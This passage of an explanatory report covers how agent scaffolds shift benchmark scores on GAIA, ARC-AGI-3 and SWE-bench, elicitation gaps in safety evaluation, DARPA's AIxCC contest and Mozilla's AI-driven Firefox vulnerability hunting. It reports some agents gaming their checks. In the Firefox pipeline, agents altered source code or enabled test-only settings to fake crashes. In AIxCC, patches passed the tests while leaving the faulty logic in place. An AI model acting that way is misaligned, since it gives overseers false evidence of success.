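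It is also unclear how much of that gap comes from planning and reviewing. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace therefore treats only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds as a clean test of structure. With Opus, both beat ReAct by similar margins, so the different tools could account for much of the gap. This matters to a developer deciding whether to add a planner to an existing agent, but it may not matter to a buyer, who gets the tools with the scaffold.

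In the clean comparison, the scaffold's structure did affect some models' scores. Haiku answered only 22.6% of Level 1 questions correctly with planner-then-executor, clearly fewer than with either of the other scaffolds. Gemini did better with planner-then-executor on Level 2, scoring 86.0% compared with 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for some model on Level 1, and Haiku's was more than twice that. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold failed. Among Anthropic's models, it held on the easier questions, but Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most on the harder ones, possibly because it already answered 83% of Level 1 questions correctly in ReAct and had much more room to improve on Level 2.

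Two other predictions had limited support. The first was that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on Level 2. It did for Anthropic's models, but the gains of 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. The second was that planning ahead would help most on questions with attached documents. This was true in one of ten comparisons, and the effect disappeared when Starace excluded the interrupted attempts. With only 16 such questions, the test could give only weak evidence for or against the prediction.

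The smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of three scores, and random variation would usually make that a few points even if the three scaffolds were identical. The large gaps may overstate how much planning scaffolds help in ordinary use. To control costs, Starace switched off the extended reasoning that current models normally do before they answer, and a written plan may partly replace that reasoning.

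More tool calls did not bring better answers. On Level 2, ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, compared with 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 in planner-then-executor. When a tool call failed, ReAct agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. Gemini in planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination on Level 2 and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. The most expensive was Sonnet in Planner-Actor-Rater, at $1.20.

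### GPT-6 Astra and the puzzle games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The Foundation tried every game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them solved completely at first sight. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

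The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the test, gives the score for a completed level as (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median number taken by people who finished the level. If people needed 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level gets zero, and later levels count for more. An agent that forgets what it has learned and has to rediscover it scores much lower, because squaring the ratio magnifies the effect of the extra actions.

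In September 2026, the Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on the 55 unpublished games it uses for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings that control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider's adapter | Rounded cost, standard scaffold | Rounded cost, provider's adapter |
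|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Differences of about a point between the adapter's scores are probably noise, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

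The two scaffolds differ in how they handle memory. The standard one gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the private reasoning that led to each move. The adapter uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. The other, called compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can continue from a shorter version.

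ARC Prize did not report separate results for the two features. The gain in the bottom row of the table is hard to explain by preserved reasoning, because the score rose by 61 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little reasoning to preserve. Better handling of the history may have mattered at least as much.

The standard scaffold made Astra play inefficiently, and it must also have kept Astra from finishing a large share of the games. The 55 games at six effort settings give 330 combinations, and the adapter's scores imply that with the adapter, Astra finished nearly all of them. But ARC Prize counted only 167 combinations that Astra finished in both scaffolds, even with the public games included.

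### Which number measures the model

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it wanted official scores to come from models without specially built scaffolds. Researchers it hired built scaffolds using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, a scaffold from Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that a score achieved with a specially built scaffold partly measures its designers' ingenuity, and that their work doesn't carry over to new problems.

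OpenAI challenged the official results in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the unpublished games. OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was publishing both kinds of result, and its written policy is now to label each with its scaffold.

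ARC Prize's original objection does not apply well to the adapter. A scaffold built for particular games can contain a person's strategy for winning them, but retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing about the games. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and in its coding agent. A better defence of the standard scaffold is that a truly general intelligence should manage with it. The model receives all the information it needs and can take notes on any of it, so poor notes are the model's fault.

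The comparison with people weakens that defence. Human testers had no notepad and couldn't run code, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model in the standard scaffold has to rebuild its understanding from notes at every turn. The adapter's score is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can work out about a new game. The standard score is measured on equal terms for every provider, but it reflects only how well a model plays when visible text is its sole memory.

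TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues instead that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. Yet TNW also acknowledges that any developer can switch on the adapter's features, so customers can have the system too. The 62.7% isn't a bare model's score either, because the standard interface is itself a scaffold.

TNW's argument is stronger on comparisons over time. Many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard scaffold. In the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. There is no score for Sol in the adapter on the unpublished games, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that it would have been well above 7.8%.

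The choice of scaffold may even change which model scores highest. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table that doesn't name the scaffold, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the Foundation's annual competition, gives standard scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Fable 5.2. If those figures are right, OpenAI's model leads by about 2 points in the summary table and trails by about 11 on the standard scores.

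### Gaps on other leaderboards

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects further cases. Some of the largest come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ran models in two scaffolds on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL's Generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort solved 46% and 12%, respectively.

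These gaps are far larger than the ones between Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. But SWE-Agent is built to repair software, while the Generalist is meant for many kinds of task. HAL's figures show how much a model's score can drop when the scaffold doesn't suit the task, and switching between mature coding products is a much smaller change.

In other cases in the collection, the model scored higher in its maker's scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 solved 58.6% in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in xAI's scaffold. But companies have a strong incentive to tune and publish their best set-up, and Arjmandi's paired tests on private coding tasks found no general advantage for the vendors' scaffolds.

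Zhang and colleagues argue from evidence like this that, on long tasks, the scaffold often accounts for more of the variation in scores than the choice between frontier models of similar ability does. They note that six leading models differed by only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro in the standardised scaffold, about half of what Opus 4.5 gained from moving to Claude Code.

The restriction to similar models matters a lot here, because models chosen for their similarity will differ little in score. The range of scaffolds matters just as much, since one poorly suited scaffold can make the effect of scaffolding look large. Zhang and colleagues say that testing a grid of models and scaffolds could refute their thesis, if scores varied more across models than across scaffolds. Dan and colleagues found that pattern on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The thesis may still hold for tasks like GAIA's, where scaffolds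 differ more in the tools they supply.

### Scores as lower bounds

Someone choosing an agent for an office wants to know how it will perform in that office's set-up. A safety evaluator wants to know what the model could do for a person who tries hard to get the most out of it, which is harder to find out. The answer may affect whether a company releases the model and with which safeguards. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation", and the difference between the measured score and that best performance the "elicitation gap".

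A score from a single scaffold is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator who took Sol's 7.8% as a measure of its ability to learn unfamiliar rules would have badly underestimated it, since any developer could have raised the score by changing two settings. In a more extreme case, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% officially, but TNW reports that it cleared every level in a scaffold built by Nvidia.

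METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, reports its main results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Starace, METR warns that proper elicitation can make a very large difference and treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

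That uneven effort makes comparisons harder. Suppose one model has a measured horizon of four hours and a newer one eight, but the evaluators tuned the scaffold only for the newer model. Both figures can be sound lower bounds even though the doubling partly comes from the tuning. Forecasts that extrapolate from such figures will overstate how fast models are improving if elicitation gets better each year, and understate it if evaluators fall behind what new models need.

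Starace's results also give little reason to expect the gap to close by itself, at least on questions that are still difficult for strong models. An earlier forecasting study that Starace cites found a gap of similar size in programming, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

The budget for each attempt also affects the bound. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum, so an evaluator who tested only the low setting would have missed most of what the model could do even in that scaffold. ARC Prize also ends an attempt at a level after five times the median number of human actions. This hardly changes the official score, since a level completed at that point would score only 4%. But a safety evaluator would want to know about slow successes, because a model that can break into a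 network is dangerous even if it takes five times as many steps as a human expert.

A score can also be too high to serve as a lower bound. The answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public, so models may have seen some of them in training. Trying many scaffolds and reporting the best result creates another upward bias. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of the three will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this second bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

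### Disclose, lock or test every pairing

Zhang and colleagues want every published score to include a description of its scaffold, covering how it builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. Disclosure takes little effort and lets others try to repeat a result, but it doesn't make two scores comparable, and readers can ignore it. ARC Prize printed both of Astra's results in one table with the scaffolds labelled, but news outlets still compared the 99.9% with a score from the other scaffold. Disclosure may also not reveal everything that matters, such as the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves in unreadable form.

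HAL's Generalist and ARC Prize's standard scaffold are both attempts to rank models like for like by running them all on the same scaffold. But any fixed design suits some models better than others. An interface that keeps only visible notes favours models that write good ones, which might be why Fable 5.2 leads there. A fixed scaffold also can't be adapted to each model, so it is a poor way to find out what a model could do.

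Testing every model in every scaffold separates the model's effect from the scaffold's and shows when a ranking reverses, but it takes many runs and can be expensive. Starace planned 6,255 runs for a fairly small grid, and ARC Prize's twelve Astra results cost about $359,000 in total for one model in two scaffolds. Some pairings are impossible. Claude, for example, can't run in an adapter that depends on OpenAI's private reasoning format. Even a complete grid covers only the scaffolds it includes, so its best score is a lower bound on what the models can achieve.

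Starace proposes a cheaper check: running the benchmark in just one alternative scaffold. If the score barely changes, that offers some reassurance, though two scaffolds can share a weakness. A large change is more informative because it shows that the original score depended on the scaffold. A safety assessment should start from the higher of the two scores and state how much time and money went into trying to raise it.

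## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: finding and patching planted bugs

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Competing systems had to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), prove they were real and repair them. Benchmarks usually give an agent one prepared task at a time, but AIxCC tested whether a complete system could work through dozens of large programs for six days without human help.

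Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The fullest account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and members of three teams, one of them the winner. The final had 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects written in C and Java. In some challenges, the teams' systems had to search a whole project, and in others only a recent change to the code. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Under the published rules (AIxCC, 2025), teams lost access to their cloud accounts when the round opened, and their systems could reach little on the internet besides the models.

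### Counting what the systems missed

The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, so they could count how many a system missed. In real software, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain, so a scan that finds 50 may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. The organisers wrote most of the bugs themselves, basing them on past vulnerabilities, so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers in training.

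The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some of that rise may come from a change in the rules, because in the semifinal a patch scored only if the same system had also proved that the bug existed.

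The 86% is also the combined result of seven systems, so anyone running only one should expect a lower figure. The numbers of accepted results below are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. A reproducer is an input that triggers a bug, usually crashing the program.

| Team | Score | Reproducers accepted | Patches accepted | Spending in the final |
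|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

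Even the winner therefore found at most 43 of the 63 planted bugs (68%), and fewer if some of its reproducers triggered real bugs that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA counted 18 of these real bugs across all teams and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Neither count gives a detection rate, because the total number of real bugs in those projects is unknown.

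### How the contest scored a patch

A reproducer earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Judging correctly whether another tool's security warning was genuine earned up to 1. A system could also link the reproducer, patch and warning for the same bug, which gained or lost up to 7 points depending on whether the links were right. The points available for everything except these links fell over time, to half at the deadline.

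Software judged each patch in stages. It applied the patch, rebuilt the project and ran the available functional tests to check that the program still worked. After the deadline, it ran the patched program on the reproducers from every team and from the organisers, so a patch that blocked only the one input its author had seen could still fail. AIxCC also banned changes to the tests and fixes that only hide a bug. One example in the rules is removing every instruction that releases memory to stop a program from releasing the same piece twice.

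Wrong submissions reduced a team's points on that challenge. The points were multiplied by 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team lost only 0.01% of its points if 90% of its submissions were accurate, and about 6% if half were. The penalty was lenient, but it still decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalties but finished 8.7 points behind.

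DARPA reports averages of 45 minutes to submit a patch and about $152 per task. The 45-minute average covers only the patches that teams submitted, not the bugs they failed to fix. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful reproducer, patch, assessment or set of links, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a vulnerability. The presentation also puts total spending at $359,000, which would pay for about 2,400 successes at $152 each. But the teams made only 590 distinct submissions, including incorrect ones, so DARPA's average probably counts duplicates or leaves out part of the spending.

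The $359,000 works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted bugs patched. This figure is high partly because several teams often paid to fix the same bug. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per accepted patch and Theori about $1,600, including the cost of finding the bugs. These figures exclude development, for which each finalist received $2 million.

### Models and fuzzers

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code, then vary it. Fuzzers cost little to run and can run continuously, but random changes rarely produce a valid input when the program requires a complex format. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write an input that fits.

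The three leading teams combined the two in different ways. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built several independent systems that shared as little as possible. Its system for C relied mostly on heavily customised fuzzing, with models supplying and varying inputs. Another, for both languages, used simpler fuzzing and made more use of models, including agents that explored the code and wrote crashing inputs themselves. For repairs, the team ran different patching agents and tested their patches against the reproducers.

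Trail of Bits, a New York security company, divided the job into fixed steps and used models only where older tools did not work well enough. The models wrote test cases for two standard fuzzers, and separate agents handled different parts of the repair (Trail of Bits, 2025). The company avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected mid-range ones to be enough for well-defined steps.

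Theori, a US and Korean company, relied mainly on AI models, with fuzzing as a backup. Its system collected suspected bugs from a conventional code analyser and from models that read the code. About 99.9% of the analyser's warnings were false alarms, so the system needed a cheap filter. Theori (2025) reports that a model scored each suspected bug for about $0.001, and an agent then investigated at most the top 20% for about $0.50 each. For 10,000 suspected bugs, this would cost at most about $1,010, compared with $5,000 to investigate them all. Another agent tried to write a reproducer for each bug that passed the investigation. The system also gave this agent's attempts to the fuzzers, which sometimes found the crash before the agent did.

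To see what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on all 63 planted bugs after the contest, with generous computing power. Fuzzing found 34 of them: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs must meet more complex conditions. The teams' systems found 22 of the bugs that fuzzing missed. Fifteen of those were in challenges limited to a recent code change, where a model could read the change and reason about what it had broken. By subtraction, all seven systems missed two bugs that fuzzing found.

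This is good evidence that models extended what fuzzing could do, especially because three of the teams that found extra bugs used little more than basic fuzzing plus models. It doesn't show which design was best, because Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the systems with individual parts removed, and breakdowns during the final hid much of the difference in ability.

### Breakdowns and the final ranking

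Team Atlanta credits its win to robustness, a variety of methods and high accuracy. But its system nearly failed because it skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule meant to stop it from patching the test programs that feed inputs to a project. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, which could have made the system skip everything. The team fixed this, but the system still silently failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

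In its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Trail of Bits credits its success to accuracy and good scores across all kinds of task. But its system scored almost nothing after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori's scored almost nothing after the fourth. The likely cause for both was a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Building it produced 47 test programs of about 21 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in all, which could fill a system's disks and crash it. Theori had also found in its own testing that the main failures came from the supporting software rather than from its approach to finding bugs.

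Other teams lost more. 42-b3yond-6ug proved the existence of almost as many bugs as the winner but got only three patches accepted, mostly because of a fault in its submission code. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, and its system was largely inactive from then on.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap in scores, and that a system which reliably ran standard fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three. Several of them belong to the winning team, which had an interest in treating reliability as a skill, but the logs and the other teams' post-mortems support their conclusion. Scaffolds changed how well a model could reason about a task in GAIA and the puzzle games, whereas in AIxCC a full disk could keep the model from receiving the task at all.

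### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

The contest rejected 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits', although both systems had tested their patches before submitting them. General coding agents did worse. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code and a minimal agent the planted bugs along with reproducers. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's were wrong. Some agents, for example, stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on iterations and left the faulty logic in place. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence that a bug is fixed than it seems, and SWE-bench and similar benchmarks depend on the same kind of evidence.

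Newer models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of scaffold and model on the same 63 bugs in February 2026 and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations repaired about 45 bugs correctly (71%), compared with 33 (52%) for Claude Code with a 2025 model. About 20% of the best combination's passing patches were still wrong. The most common fault was a patch that stopped the crash but changed the program's normal behavior.

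The model mattered more than the scaffold, which usually made a difference of only a few patches. The coding benchmarks show the same pattern, though the researchers ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. They also had a model choose between patches from several agents. Three candidates were usually enough to match or beat the best single agent, perhaps because a clumsy fix is easier to spot next to a clean one.

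An off-the-shelf agent in early 2026 thus repaired about as many planted bugs as all seven contest systems together had in 2025. The agent's job was easier, since it received a reproducer for every bug and didn't have to divide its time among dozens of projects. Specialised scaffolds may still help. *Prism* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the wider AIxCC collection, at least 27 percentage points more than the systems it was compared with. *PatchIsland*, which combines different patching agents, repaired 84 of 92. These sets are larger than the final's 63, so the repair rates aren't directly comparable with those from the final. Newer models have also been announced since February, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber in November, which is designed to find and patch vulnerabilities (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance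 — and safety guardrails*).

### From the contest to real projects

All seven teams released their systems as open source, but few outsiders could run them. Half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems still depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines. Some teams had published versions for a single computer, including Trail of Bits, which advertised that its system could run on a laptop.

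Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, adapted three of the winner's bug-finding systems to run on one large machine. This took between one and about four person-days per system. They then searched eight real projects, limiting each search to 24 hours and $50 of model use, and found ten previously unknown bugs. People reviewed every patch before sending it to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers. When the paper appeared, the maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed another, and not yet replied to the other six reports.

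DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA had paid out $830,000. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and one of its researchers said getting permission was the biggest obstacle.

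These results show that the methods work outside the contest, but not that a system would find 86% of the vulnerabilities in a real project, or even the 68% that the winner may have found. The planted bugs were often fairly easy, and some were obvious backdoors that could be patched by deleting them. The organisers also supplied a working build of each project and the test programs needed to reach the bugs, and they didn't score five challenges that lacked such programs. Teams that moved on to real software had to adapt their systems to less orderly inputs and to write reports that people could read.

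The contest also imposed little or no penalty for wrong or duplicate submissions. After its breakdown, Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 reproducers for one vulnerability. The scoring software could recognise them as duplicates, which carried no accuracy penalty, but maintainers would have had to sort through them themselves. Being wrong half of the time lowered a team's score by only 6%, and maintainers would lose far more trust in such a sender. They also have to decide how serious each bug is and whether an attacker could really reach it. In AIxCC, a patch for a harmless crash could earn as many points as one for a flaw that let an attacker take over the machine.

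## Firefox: 423 security fixes in one month

The people who maintain real software do much of the work that AIxCC left out. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, have to get fixes to hundreds of millions of users without breaking anything. In April 2026 they shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Language models had found most of the flaws they fixed.

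### From abandoned trials to Mythos Preview

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, by three Mozilla engineers, describes the company's first trials with language models, in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and pointed out possible vulnerabilities. The trials showed some promise but produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

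Anthropic made the next attempt. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, so Anthropic's researchers looked for a harder test. They collected past Firefox vulnerabilities, and the next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them. But it might have seen some of them in training, so the researchers asked it to find unknown flaws in the current version of Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

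Three Anthropic researchers checked the first finding by hand before reporting it. By the time they had filed it, Opus had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might not be security problems. The search covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), so most of the reports that weren't vulnerabilities still led to fixes.

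Mozilla's engineers then built their own scaffold on top of their existing fuzzing systems. They started with Opus 4.6, watched its runs live and adjusted the instructions. Later they switched to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic gave a group of large technology companies early access through Project Glasswing. Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026) explains that Mozilla was not part of the project and got the model through its existing work with Anthropic. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview.

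### From a source file to a released fix

Firefox has tens of thousands of source files, too many to search them all equally thoroughly. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) reports an interview in which Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead explained how Mozilla chooses which files to search. A model gives each file two scores, one for how likely it is to contain a memory error and one for how easily a web page can reach the code. Mozilla combines these scores with records of earlier runs, such as how thoroughly agents have already searched the file and whether they kept finding known bugs.

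Each job then gets one file and its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that Mozilla deletes afterwards. The agent can read the code and build Firefox. It forms a theory about a flaw, writes a web page that should trigger it, and loads the page in a build of Firefox that includes AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program and prints a report when Firefox misuses memory. If nothing happens, the agent revises its theory and tries again. In one case, it triggered a 15-year-old bug on its fourteenth try.

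A second agent checks how the first one got its crash, because some agents cheated. They changed Firefox's source code to create a vulnerability, or switched on developer settings that no ordinary user would have. Agents may change the code only when they are looking for a way out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs a web page. They may then alter the code inside that process, because an attacker who had already taken it over could do the same.

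Findings that pass this check go into a database. Mozilla removes duplicates of known bugs, and its staff decide how serious each remaining bug is and who should fix it. Another agent proposes a patch, rebuilds Firefox and runs the test page again to see whether the crash is gone. An engineer then writes the actual patch, a second engineer reviews it, and others test it and manage its release. Mozilla found that scaffolds can move between projects but this wider pipeline can't, because it depends on each project's code, tools and procedures.

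### What the reproducer changed

Before 2026, AI-written security reports had a bad reputation among maintainers. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* calls scepticism about them "earned". Anyone could produce a convincing report in a minute by pasting code into a chatbot, while an engineer might need hours to show it was wrong. If, hypothetically, one report in twenty were real and each took two hours to check, Mozilla's engineers would spend 40 hours checking reports for every real bug they found.

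A reproducer moves most of that work from the engineer to the machine. The agent has to make the browser crash before anyone reads its report, and an engineer can confirm the crash by opening the test page. The page also helps the engineer fix the bug, because it shows where the program goes wrong and makes a patch easy to test. Mozilla's engineers said they trusted Anthropic's earlier reports because they included small test cases, detailed demonstrations and suggested patches.

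Grinstead told Help Net Security that the pipeline had produced fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most came from agents that had changed some precondition, such as by enabling a setting meant only for tests, and Mozilla updated the scaffold each time to prevent a repeat. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* doesn't give the total number of findings, but the pipeline accounted for roughly 345 of April's fixes. If those were its only valid findings, 14 false positives would be about 4% of its reports.

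The low rate depends on the type of bug. AddressSanitizer either reports a memory error or it doesn't, so the agent has a clear goal and can't claim success without meeting it. A missing permission check may not cause a crash, so a team looking for such flaws needs another way to confirm them. Cloudflare, which ran a multi-stage pipeline on its own code, had 20,799 candidate findings to filter. The reproducer also doesn't show how many flaws the agents missed.

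### The 423 fixes

The April total covers all sources and severity levels. Mozilla gives exact figures for the first two rows below and divides the other 111 fixes roughly into thirds.

| How the flaw came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in Mozilla's pipeline | About 37 |
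| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of the fixes, or 73%. The rows that don't involve Mozilla's AI pipeline add up to about 78 fixes, still more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Some of the outside reports probably also came from people using AI, since Mozilla had noticed a sharp rise in them over the previous few months.

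Willison's (2026) blog post *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, named after Mozilla's own post, lists the monthly figures from Mozilla's chart. Mozilla shipped 258 security fixes in all of 2025, then 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April figure slightly exceeded the total for the previous fifteen months. The chart counts fixes by the month they shipped, so part of the April peak reflects the timing of a large release.

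Readers who looked for 271 entries in Mozilla's security advisories found only three large ones for the internal discoveries. Mozilla used to group flaws its own staff found under a single CVE, the number that identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue. The three entries for Firefox 150 covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because the entries also included bugs found by other methods.

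More than 100 people contributed code. In a TechCrunch article reposted by MEXC, Grinstead described the work on the bugs: "every single one is one engineer writing a patch and one engineer reviewing it". For the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, that makes 542 tasks, or about five for each of 100 contributors. Engineers usually used the models' patches only as a guide. Grinstead said of the patching, "We have not found it to be automatable."

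In one of Vo's examples, an agent proposed a correct repair for the place where the crash occurred, but an experienced engineer recognised the same mistake in several related places and widened the patch to cover them. The automatic retest would have passed either version, because it only checks that the original test page no longer causes a crash. Team Atlanta found the same weakness when it reviewed patches for the AIxCC bugs by hand. Mozilla could do this much work by hand because it has paid browser engineers and could take them off other tasks for a few weeks. A project with two volunteers would have had to leave most of the 271 reports waiting.

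### High severity and working attacks

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Moderate flaws require unusual and complicated steps from the victim, and low ones are mostly nuisances, such as harmless crashes. Mozilla reserves its top rating, critical, for flaws that are publicly known or that attackers already use.

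Mozilla generally rates a flaw as high severity when AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous type of memory error, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. The rating doesn't mean that anyone has built a working attack. Trying to build one for each flaw would take time away from repairs, and an engineer who failed might wrongly conclude that the flaw was harmless.

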